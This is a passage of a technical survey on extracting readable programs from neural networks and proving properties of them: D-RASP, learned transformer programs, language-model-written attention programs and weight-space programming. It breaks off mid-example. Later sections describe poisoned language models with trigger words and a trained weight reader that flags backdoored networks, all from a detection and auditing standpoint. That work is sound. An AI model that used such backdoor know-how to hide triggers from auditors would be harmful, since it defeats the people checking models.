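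At each position, a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as the sum of two lists, one for the token and one for its position, and every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to it. After a few layers, the sum no longer shows where each part came from. D-RASP instead stores the parts as separate variables.

Take an attention head in the first layer. Let E be the matrix that turns a token into a list of numbers, P the matrix that does this for a position, and Q and K the head's own weight matrices. The head's score for a pair of positions q and k is

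(E·token_q + P·pos_q)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token_k + P·pos_k)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` with its own table of numbers. The token-with-token table is EᵀQᵀKE. It has a row and a column for every symbol, so one can read off how strongly an "a" attends to an earlier "b", which can't be read from Q and K alone. The four terms add up exactly to the head's original score. The translation continues in the same way through the later layers.

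Layer normalisation is an obstacle to this. Before each head and feed-forward layer, the network subtracts the mean from the list and divides the result by roughly its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The division is a problem because the divisor depends on the whole list, so the terms can't be handled separately. Suppose two variables contribute 3 and 1 to some entry. If the divisor were always 2, they would always contribute 1.5 and 0.5 after the division, but a change in any third variable changes the divisor and rescales both contributions.

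Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a constant, tuned to change the network's outputs as little as possible. They prove that if the replacement doesn't change the outputs at all, some D-RASP program computes exactly what the network computes. In practice the replacement usually changes the outputs somewhat, and if it changes them too much, the method fails at this step.

### From sixteen million lines to three

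The exact program is far too long to read, because every head makes a new version of every existing variable. In a network with four heads per layer, the program starts with two variables, token and position. The four heads each add a version of both, which makes ten variables. The feed-forward layer, split into a separate function for each input, doubles the total to 20. Every further layer multiplies the total by ten, so there are 2,000 variables when the fourth layer starts. Each head in that layer needs a `select` for every pair of variables, so the layer needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million. The full program for four layers has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for one layer.

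Huang and colleagues avoid writing this program out. They first prune connections between whole components, such as the link from one head to another, where a single connection can stand for a great many lines. Every connection gets a gate, and training adjusts the gates to minimise

(difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ · (expected number of connections kept)

This is the trade-off between disagreement and length that defines extraction in general. A closed gate replaces the signal on its connection with a constant. The method then unfolds the remaining connections into separate paths, prunes the paths, and then prunes individual `select` operations. Repeating this with different values of λ gives programs of different lengths.

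The method then tries to replace each element-wise operation with a function from a small library, such as one that turns the largest entry into 1 and all the others into 0. It also tries to replace tables of numbers with simple conditions such as `k == q` or `k == q - 1`. It keeps a replacement only if the program still agrees with the network. If no condition fits a table, the method looks for a version with few non-zero entries, all of them whole numbers.

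For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56 lines and the 16 million lines both shrink to the same three:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores     = project(a1, inp == out)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first line has no `select`, so it weights all positions equally and `a1` holds each character's share of the string. The second line gives each character a score proportional to its share, and the third turns the scores into probabilities. On "babc" the shares are 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for c, so the answer is b. Leaving ties aside, this program is right on strings of any length, because the most frequent character always has the largest share. When Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer networks from different random starts, pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program.

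Copying takes more steps. The network receives a list of different numbers and a separator, and has to repeat the list. Lightly simplified, the extracted program is:

```
s1         = select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q - 1)
a1         = aggregate(s1, token)
s2         = select(k=a1, q=token, k == q)
a2         = aggregate(s2, token)
scores     = project(a2, inp == out)
prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
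```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23. The first two lines label every position with the token before it:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a1 | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token is 23. Line 3 finds the position labeled 23, line 4 fetches the token there, which is 6, and the program writes 6. A special case at the separator fetches the first number, and the bias produces the end marker when no number is left to copy. An automatic procedure recovered this pattern, which interpretability researchers already knew from language models and call an induction head.

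The program depends on the numbers being different. If 23 appeared twice in the list, two positions would have the label 23, and line 4 would blend the tokens at both.

Averages also make it harder to count, but one extracted program still manages to track the depth of nested brackets, up to a limit of four. With uniform weights, `aggregate` gives only the shares of opening and closing brackets, and a share of 3/5 could mean three brackets or thirty. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one. After the start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 2/5, twice the start marker's share, so the depth is 2. The program allows another opening bracket as long as this difference is less than four times the start marker's share.

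That rule isn't written in the program, however. The comparison happens in the line `element_wise_op(a1)`, which is still a small neural network, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from its outputs on sample inputs. Across all the programs they list, library functions replaced only 19% of the feed-forward operations and 34% of the `select` tables. For tasks with 150 symbols, a single table that pairs symbols can hold 22,500 numbers. Some of these programs would therefore be more complex for a verifier than their line counts suggest. The most-frequent and copying programs don't have this problem because every operation in them is explicit.

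### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. A program agrees with the network on an input only if the two give the same prediction at every scored position. This is a demanding test. If disagreements were independent, agreement of 99.8% per position would mean agreement on only about 90% of answers with 50 positions. An extraction counted as a success if agreement reached 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens:

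| | Programs found where the network handles longer inputs | Programs found where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the results in the right-hand column to the networks rather than to the method. They argue that networks that don't generalise probably rely on many special cases, so there is no short program to find. Some of their evidence supports this well. Two networks learned the copying task perfectly at training lengths. The smaller one still copied 99.1% of lists correctly at lengths above 100, and the method extracted a program from it. The larger one copied none of those longer lists correctly, and extraction failed. The parity and addition networks never properly learned their tasks. At training lengths, the best parity network was right on 93.9% of inputs and the best addition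 network on 50%.

The five failures in the left-hand column are a problem for this reading. All five networks scored 100% at every length tested, but replacing the divisor in layer normalisation changed their behaviour too much. One of them tracked brackets nested up to three deep. The method found programs for depths of 2, 4 and 12, so it would be odd if depth 3 alone had no simple solution. It seems more likely that this network makes some use of the changing divisor, which the method can't translate. Huang and colleagues accept that such cases can occur but call them uncommon. Five out of 22 tasks on which networks generalised doesn't seem that uncommon. (One of the five may support their side. In that language, the last symbol other than 2 has to be 0, and theory predicts that C-RASP, a closely related dialect, can't express it.)

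They also repeated the extraction on six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths and poor beyond them, this time requiring the program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Extraction now worked for three of the six, so those earlier failures came from having to reproduce erratic answers on long inputs. For the other three, agreement stayed near zero once the divisor was constant.

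Successful extraction is also less closely linked to generalisation when networks are trained from different random starts. Ten networks learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs more than once. All ten generalised, but extraction worked on only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten networks generalised, but extraction still produced programs from two.

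I would therefore not treat a failed extraction as evidence that a network has no short program, unless the layer-normalisation step succeeded and the failure came later. Even then, it would be evidence only about programs in D-RASP. The parity loop, for example, is four lines of Python, and these results are not evidence about whether some other network could learn it. The pattern of successes is also a problem for safety work, because the networks that most need checking are the ones that go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and extraction produced programs that covered such inputs for few of those networks.

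### Transformers built to be readable

The alternative is to restrict the network before training so that every part of it corresponds to a line of code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced this approach. Each variable has its own slot in the residual stream, so variables are never added together. Each attention head takes one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A table assigns a single key value to each query value, and the head copies from the closest position that matches, or from the start of the sequence if none does. A second kind of head counts matches, and the feed-forward layers are look-up tables.

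These choices are all-or-nothing, but gradient-based training needs choices it can adjust gradually, so during training a head uses a weighted mixture of the candidates. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. Training also adds random noise to try out alternatives. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the weights are 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, but 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. Training lowers the temperature step by step (annealing). At the end, the method picks the top candidate for each choice and converts the result into Python by fixed rules. Friedman and colleagues report that these networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks from sorting to finding names in text.

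The Python program and the final network compute the same function by design, so the main difficulty is now training rather than agreement between the two. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 240 such networks on each of nine tasks. On addition, the best network got 75% of output tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. A later network, trained on better examples, got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures of options. The program extracted at that point got 14.2% right, because the later parts of the network had adapted to the mixtures.

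A program with a perfect test score could still be wrong. One that had to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs answered six when given seven 4s. The cause was visible in the code, which counted to seven correctly but couldn't output 7 because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were correct on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. Testing every list proved them correct on this domain without a solver. On a related task, the SMT solver Z3 took about 100 minutes for lists of six values and hadn't finished lists of seven after eight hours, while running the program on every such list was feasible.

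A program can also be hard to understand as a whole even when its parts are readable. The programs for ranking values by frequency had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes in them but did not recover the full algorithm.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues adapted this design to arithmetic. Each slot in their Discrete Transformer holds a single number. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, while small feed-forward networks usually combine two numbers into one. The output is a weighted sum of the slots. Gradually lowering the temperature from 10 to 0.1 pushes each part of the network towards selecting specific numbers instead of blending several.

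The method extracts code for each part of the network separately. For each attention head, it uses validation data to test whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest value within a window. Some heads do neither, but in the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, the rest of the network didn't use those heads' output. For each small feed-forward network, the method records inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression on them with PySR, which uses a genetic algorithm. It then works backwards from the output, substituting the code for each part and dropping slots whose output weight is very small.

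The tests covered 29 tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, excluding benchmark tasks whose rules PySR's operators can't express. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. MIPS can't handle the other five tasks, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object. The extracted programs' errors were small on all five.

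| Task with accuracy below 1.00 | Accuracy of the program | Typical error of the program | Typical error of the network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last column is the square root of the reported training loss. It nearly equals the program's error in every row, so the networks probably never learned these tasks properly and the extraction lost little. Zhang and colleagues note that the design may need more layers as sequences get longer if a task must combine many positions or track a state.

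The high scores also apply to a narrow setting. All sequences had ten inputs and ten outputs. The program for a running total adds the latest total to the number nine places back, which is the next input only because there are ten inputs. On a list of twenty, it would add the wrong numbers. The program for a running total modulo 3 is even more closely tied to its training data. MIPS found `(b+a)%3` for this task. Here, if s is the previous total plus the new input, the extracted formula comes to roughly

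0.90 + 0.155s − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53)

The formula is a curve with no remainder operation. For s from 0 to 4, it rounds to the correct remainders, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. No other sums can occur when every input is 0, 1 or 2. For s = 5, it gives about 1.3, although the remainder is 2.

### What a small coefficient does to a proof

The program for the parity of the last two bits shows how the raw output of this method relates to the clean formulas that Zhang and colleagues report. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code computes

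v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10p + 0.07p

The two terms in p come from two attention heads that both fetch the previous bit. Multiplying out the first line gives

v = 3.57xp − 1.464x − 1.464p − 0.010

and substituting this into the second gives

output = 0.990x + 0.990p − 1.999xp + 0.006

The reported formula is x + p − 2xp, which is an exact way to write XOR for bits. The two versions compare as follows:

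| p, x | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted code | 0.006 | 0.995 | 0.995 | −0.014 |
| Clean formula | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After rounding to the nearest whole number, they agree on all four possible inputs, which proves that tidying up the coefficients is safe here.

The same step isn't safe for the program that adds the last two numbers. Its printed output line is 1.00x + 1.00p + 0.01p, with two p terms because two heads again fetch the same number. The reported formula is x + p, which leaves out the 0.01p. If x is 0 and p is 60, the reported formula gives 60, but the printed code gives 60.6, which rounds to 61. A one-line proof that x + p is the correct sum for all whole numbers would therefore be about a different program from the one extracted.

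The printed coefficients are themselves rounded to two decimals, and the program's tiny test error suggests that the exact coefficient of p is much closer to 1 than 1.01. Call it c, and take the coefficient of x to be exactly 1. The rounded answer is then correct as long as

|c − 1| · |p| < 0.5

This holds for whole numbers up to 49 when c = 1.01 and up to 2,499 when c = 1.0002. Unless c is exactly 1, the program fails for large enough numbers, so a sound proof has to keep the coefficient and state the range of inputs it covers.

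## Having a language model write the program

Most of the searches described so far assemble programs from a small stock of parts. MIPS, for example, tries formulas of up to six symbols. A language model has no such limit, and its training on human code helps it produce plausible programs. But it usually writes unrestricted Python, which is very hard to prove anything about. In 2026, researchers tried either showing a language model how part of a network behaves and asking for code that does the same, or giving it the network's weights.

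### From an attention pattern to Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas looked for a program for every attention head in four language models. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), a head's attention pattern is an n-by-n table. Each row holds the weights with which one token draws on the tokens of the text, and these weights add up to 1. In three of the four models, a token can't draw on later tokens, so every entry above the table's diagonal is zero.

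A D-RASP translation starts from the head's own matrices. Here, the program has to predict the table from the text alone, so this is behavioural extraction applied to one part of a network. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on short, simple stories and record the head's attention tables.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, as pairs of tokens with a number.
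3. Ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the whole table.
4. Run the function on other sentences and score it. Code that crashes scores 0.
5. Show Claude the sentences on which the function did best and worst, next to the real attention, and ask for one revision.
6. Keep whichever version scores higher on held-out sentences.

The four models, BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, have 1,664 heads between them. Writing programs for all of them cost about $150, or 9 cents per head.

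### Scoring a program by overlap

The score is intersection over union (IoU). Each cell of the table has a real weight and a predicted weight. IoU is the sum of the smaller weight in each cell divided by the sum of the larger weight in each cell. Identical tables score 1, and tables with no overlap score 0.

Suppose a head reads "Lily went home", and the program always draws on the first word:

| Token | Real weights on Lily, went, home | Predicted weights | Sum of smaller values | Sum of larger values |
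|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| went | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| home | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The IoU is 2.7 / 3.3, or 82%. A program that always draws on the previous word would score 2.0 / 4.0, or 50%. If a revision puts 0.9 on the first word and 0.1 on the current one, the score rises to 2.9 / 3.1, or 94%.

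Because every row adds up to 1 in both tables, the score has a simple meaning. If the program puts a share s of the attention in the right place, then

IoU = s / (2 − s), and so s = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

In the example, s is 0.9. Hayes and colleagues report mean best scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. Heads with these scores have about 82%, 85% and 88% of their attention in the right place, respectively. BERT, which lets tokens attend to later ones, had the lowest scores.

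The paper concludes that larger models are easier to fit, but its figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama without explaining the difference. It also describes the scores in Llama-3B as generally moderate, compared with high-confidence matches in GPT-2.

### A head's own program was seldom its best match

Hayes and colleagues tested every program written for a model's heads on each of its heads and kept the one that scored best. That program had been written for a different head 95.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9% of the time in TinyLlama. In GPT-2, 6 of 144 heads scored best with their own program, where chance would give 1. In TinyLlama, about 1 of 704 did, as expected by chance.

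The differences were also large. According to the appendix, choosing from the whole library raised the mean score from 46% to 61% in GPT-2 and from 28% to 67% in TinyLlama. Claude was therefore poor at working out what a particular head does, but it produced a varied set of candidates, and much of the fit came from trying them all.

A program rarely ends up describing the head Claude wrote it for. Its comments explain the original head, which is a reason to distrust them. The program itself can still be used, because what matters is how well it matches the head it now describes.

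### Replacing heads with programs

A program can closely resemble a head and still miss what the head contributes. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention tables in the running models with the programs' tables, starting with the best-fitting heads. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct next token less probability. With 25% of heads replaced, the average increase was as low as 16%, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 14% less probability than before. The test texts were of the same kind as those used to write the programs, so other texts might give worse results.

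The team compared this figure with two controls. For the first, they had Claude sort the programs into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic programs, and gave each head a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. The right programs do far better, but this is a weak test, because a wrong pattern passes misleading information to every later layer.

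Deleting the head is a tougher comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference between the two until about a quarter of the heads had been removed.

Hayes and colleagues think this is because the easiest heads to fit are largely attention sinks, which put nearly all their weight on the first token. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token has useful information. The first token can't draw on later ones, so attending to it provides no information about the rest of the text. A one-line program copies such a head almost perfectly, but removing the head would also do little harm.

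A program can also get a high overlap score while missing the part of a head that matters. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token and 5% on the subject of the sentence. A program that always picks the first token scores 0.95 / 1.05, or about 90%, but misses the only part that depends on the sentence. Many heads in Llama-3B seem to combine a sink with an occasional second function.

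The programs also did well on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where replacing 30–40% of heads didn't noticeably lower the models' accuracy. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do, but the deletion control contradicts this for two of the models. Deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and roughly a third in TinyLlama. The evidence is better for Llama-3B, where replacing heads with programs did less harm than deleting them. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 7 points either way.

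### What one could prove about these programs

The programs replace only an attention head's choice of which positions to attend to. The rest of the model stays neural, including the matrices that transform the information from those positions, the feed-forward layers, and all the other heads. One could prove that a program makes every token attend to the token before it in any sentence, but this would not determine which word the model predicts next.

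If a program puts a share s of a token's attention in the right place, the list of numbers the head outputs for that token provably moves by at most (1 − s) times the largest distance between any two of the lists it could fetch. With s at 0.88, the output moves by at most 12% of that distance. However, 0.88 is an average over test sentences, and s could be much lower on a new one. Later layers can also magnify a small shift. If the program permanently replaces the head, as in the small GPT-2 circuit that closes quotation marks, a proof about the modified model doesn't depend on how closely the program resembles the original head.

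A more basic problem is that the programs can call spaCy and NLTK, two standard libraries for processing language. The usual spaCy models for English use a trained neural network to label parts of speech and grammatical relations, so a line of Python that picks out a verb's subject looks symbolic but depends on that network. Proving anything about that line for all sentences would require proving what spaCy returns for all sentences. Programs that use only token positions and exact matches between tokens avoid this problem. These include the first-token programs, which are the easiest to verify but often describe heads that barely matter.

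### Decompiling a network that plays Breakout

Language models can also work from the weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) credits researchers at MIT with coining the term weight-space programming on 2 November 2026. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, guided by a plain-language description and without the usual training. The MIT team reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout in a single reply.

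In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days and added a test of extraction. They gave Astra's network to two agents, one running on Astra and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent received the weights, the network's layout, and the game's rules and source code, and had to write a Python program that plays exactly as the network does. It could analyse the weights with code, but its instructions forbade running the network, any of its layers, or the game. Nothing enforced the ban, though another agent later checked and found no breach.

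The agents finished in about four and six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and over 1,000 games both programs and the network averaged 502.9 points. The agents also agreed on how the network works:

- Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving.
- Four more predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls.
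- The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

The network ignores the bricks and simply returns the ball. This matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the weights.

Two further tests make it unlikely that the agents had just written a good Breakout program of their own. The same two models decompiled three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and the resulting programs again matched the networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. The models also produced matching programs for Astra's network when nobody had told them what game it played.

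Agreement on 49,189 states is only a test, but a proof shouldn't be hard to get. If every weight leading from the brick inputs is exactly zero, the bricks can't affect the network's move. If the network then depends only on the paddle, the ball and the ball's previous position, the 10-by-10 board allows at most 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 combinations. Running the network and the program on all of them would show whether the two always choose the same move.

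### Trained networks are harder to read

The decompiled network had started out as a program. Astra designed a strategy and then encoded it in weights that work like switches. The weights of a network trained on the game look quite different, as Goworek and colleagues found:

| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
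| Trained by reinforcement learning | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Astra's written network uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units, so an agent can trace each one, whereas every unit in the trained network depends slightly on almost all of its inputs. Turning a written network into Python reverses the translation that produced it, much as earlier projects recovered RASP programs from networks that Tracr had compiled. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes written game networks as "programs in network form". In that study, a single training update with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, eliminated most of a written network's success, so the structure that makes such networks readable may not survive even brief training.

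All the networks that the Turing Institute's agents turned into code came from language models, so the result is weak evidence that agents could find a program in a trained network. The obvious next experiment is to give the same agents a trained network and the same tools.

For trained networks, the Turing Institute team asked only which game the network played. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game all 12 times for the four networks from the MIT study, and did no better than chance once the weights were shuffled. But most of this information is easy to see in the first layer. During training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If an object never appears on some square, the corresponding input is always zero and its weights stay at their small starting values. A heatmap of the first layer therefore shows roughly where each kind of object appeared,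 and a person can often recognise the game from it.

The rules of a game are harder to find because they depend on how the layers work together. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original study. Astra recovered the layout of each board but mostly missed what the actions do. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it located all nine holes and named the game, but reported that the player hits a mole by stepping on it. The correct action was to stand still, and a program extracted from this network would need to include that rule.

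Another test used a task with no obvious program, recognising handwritten digits. Astra wrote networks for it without seeing any images, and they averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%. The trained network has evidently learned something that Astra couldn't write as rules, and an extraction method would have to find a program for it.

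Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical about reading weights. He gave Opus 5.5 the weights of trained image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, and no tools. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Opus identified the collection and noticed that the output weights fell into a group of four and a group of six. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which does not affect how the network recognises images. Opus calculated the new positions of the two groups from the weights, but it named the classes from memory in the collection's usual order, so it mistook the outputs for cars and trucks for deer and horses. In a classifier for satellite images, it labelled the output for trees "frog".

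These results come mostly from single runs with one model. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so they provide little evidence about agents that can run code. They show that a correct description of a network is weak evidence that the language model read the weights, especially when the network was trained on something well known.

Safety auditors would like to find hidden behaviour in language models this way. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of models with 190 million parameters, one clean and one poisoned so that a trigger word makes it write gibberish. Astra read the weights as plain text and couldn't run code. It picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training. When the poison was added afterwards, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.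 It never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark of reading, fixing and writing weights, concludes that models still lack the precision for targeted repairs.

### Training a model to read weights

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the language models in these tests were not specially trained to read weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to do this. It reads tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

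They first trained the reader to predict a transformer's output from its weights. When it had to compute a whole feed-forward block in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%. The block adds its result to its input, so a reader can also get 45% by looking only at the input. The team then had the reader multiply just one matrix by one list of numbers at a time and left everything else to ordinary code. With five such multiplications per prediction, accuracy reached 99% on transformers the reader had never seen.

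This doesn't extract anything. Running the transformer directly would give the same answers with far less computation, and people wrote the code that chains the steps together. The reader learned the individual multiplications but could not combine them. Combining them was the hard part, and an extracted program has to describe how to do it.

The second experiment looked for backdoors, in which a trigger token makes a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. Kabra and colleagues trained the reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether any of its units are dead. The networks used for training had harmless defects but no backdoors. They combined the answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score. When a clean network was paired with one that had a standard backdoor, the backdoored network had the higher score in 93% of pairs. This fell to 81% for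 a mixture of attacks, some designed to leave fainter traces.

Simple statistics can do better than the reader on attacks that suit them. On the standard backdoor within that mixture, one hand-made measure scored 93% and the reader scored 89%. On a much fainter version of the backdoor, the measure dropped to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, while the reader scored 77%.

The reader is still some way from practical use. At a threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 22 would be real. An alarm also comes without a program or a trigger, so an analyst has nothing to verify and can at best use it to decide which networks to examine first.

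### Writing weights that come with a proof

A written network that is so easy to turn back into a program should also be easy to prove things about directly. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) tested this. A language model received a specification in plain language and wrote a Python script that sets every weight of a network, without data or training. The team then tried to prove that the network is exactly right on every input in a stated domain. They succeeded for 12 of 15 networks. One of the 12, which calculates days of the week, first needed a correction because a constant of 4 instead of 5 had made every answer one day off.

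The first obstacle to such proofs is rounding. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, exactly. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum never total more than this, no step needs rounding and the order of addition doesn't matter. Running the network on an input then gives its exact output, so running it on every input in the domain is a proof. The same is true, after scaling, of weights that are short binary fractions, such as 1/4, but trained weights rarely have either form.

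The second obstacle is the number of inputs. One network checks 16-digit card numbers with the Luhn rule, which doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and requires the total of all 16 values to be a multiple of 10. There are 10^16 possible numbers, too many to run, but the written network's hidden units depend only on the total. Each position contributes at most 9, so the total lies between 0 and 144. The proof therefore covered every card number with 145 cases and took a tenth of a second.

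A proof can also reveal where a network stops working. A network that finds shortest paths passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but the attempt to prove it correct showed that it reports any distance above 4,096 as 4,096. Running the network confirmed that, on a path whose steps are 5 long, the first wrong answer comes at step 820, where the true distance is 4,100. In another test, the team changed single weights in the written networks. Random testing on 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong, while the proof methods determined whether each changed network was correct.

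The team also generated 30 new specifications with random details, to rule out answers recalled from training data. The first attempts at 25 of them were provably exact. The other five were tax schedules. Their accuracy was tested rather than proved, and their networks stayed within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that a program is simpler than a network if one only wants the rule. A written network makes sense where the hardware only runs networks. It also makes sense as a test case for interpretability methods, because the right answer is known in advance.

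*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) takes a similar approach to controllers. A language model writes the weights of a policy, and a model checker calculates the probability that the policy meets a requirement. In 18 runs on three small problems, every policy achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt. A harder requirement was that a taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. One policy met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the listed states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the policy's actions in the other states. This raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0.

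Both results are possible because the policy never reaches most of the states. A single mistake on the taxi's route, like the missing step down in VIPER's corridor, can still make every run fail. The model checker found the fault, and the language model fixed it in one more edit. The same check would work on a trained policy, since it only requires the network's action in each state the policy can reach. In practice, the check is limited by the number of states, and the largest of these problems had 16,496.

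Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same shapes on examples. Training completely solved their Sudoku task, checking whether a filled grid is valid, but failed on card numbers. After about 10 million examples, the trained networks were right 49–51% of the time on a balanced test, which is no better than chance. A likely reason is that knowing even 15 of the 16 digits doesn't change the probability that a card number is valid, so training has no partial success to build on. The written network proves that a program for the task fits in a network of this shape, but training didn't find one, so an extraction method could not have recovered one from the trained network.

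## Carrying a proof from the program to the network

Bhattacharjee and colleagues could prove properties of their networks directly because a language model had chosen convenient weights. For a trained network, one can instead prove a property of an extracted program, but applying the result to the network requires a second proof that the network behaves like the program. Without that second proof, the network may still violate the property, as the five-input network did on the two inputs where it differed from its program.

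Let D be the declared domain, P the program and f the network. The full argument is:

1. For every x in D, P(x) has the property.
2. For every x in D, f(x) = P(x).
3. Therefore, for every x in D, f(x) has the property.

Line 2 links the program to the network. An engineer who installs the program or puts a guard around the network doesn't need line 2.

Line 2 is a claim about the network, so proving it can run into the same explosion of cases as any other proof about a network. A solver that can prove the link could often have proved the property directly. But a single link can support many proofs, including proofs about long runs. For example, if a program made the same move as Astra's Breakout network in every position, the two would play identical games. An inductive proof that the program never misses the ball would then apply to the network too.

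### Exact equivalence

The strongest link between the program and the network is a proof that they agree on every input in D. A solver searches for an input x in D with P(x) ≠ f(x). It either finds one, which shows where the program misdescribes the network, or proves that none exists. If D is small and finite, running both on every input checks this without a solver.

Some properties need agreement in only one direction. A proof that the program never starts a machine under some condition carries over to the network if the program starts the machine whenever the network does. For example, the program "x1, and at least one of x2 and x3" starts the machine on 12 of the 32 inputs, including all 8 on which the five-input network starts it. The program never starts the machine when x1 is false, so the network doesn't either. This program agrees with the network on 28 inputs, fewer than the earlier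 program's 30, but the proof still carries over because in all four disagreements the program starts the machine and the network doesn't.

### A bound on the error

When outputs are numbers, such as a braking force, a program will almost never match a trained network exactly. A proof about the program can still carry over to the network if the difference between their outputs is bounded. If |f(x) − P(x)| ≤ e for every x in D, and the program meets its requirement with a margin greater than e, then the network meets the requirement too.

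For example, suppose a car must brake with a force of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, whenever the gap ahead is 10 metres or less. The extracted program is

brake = 0.9 − 0.02 · gap

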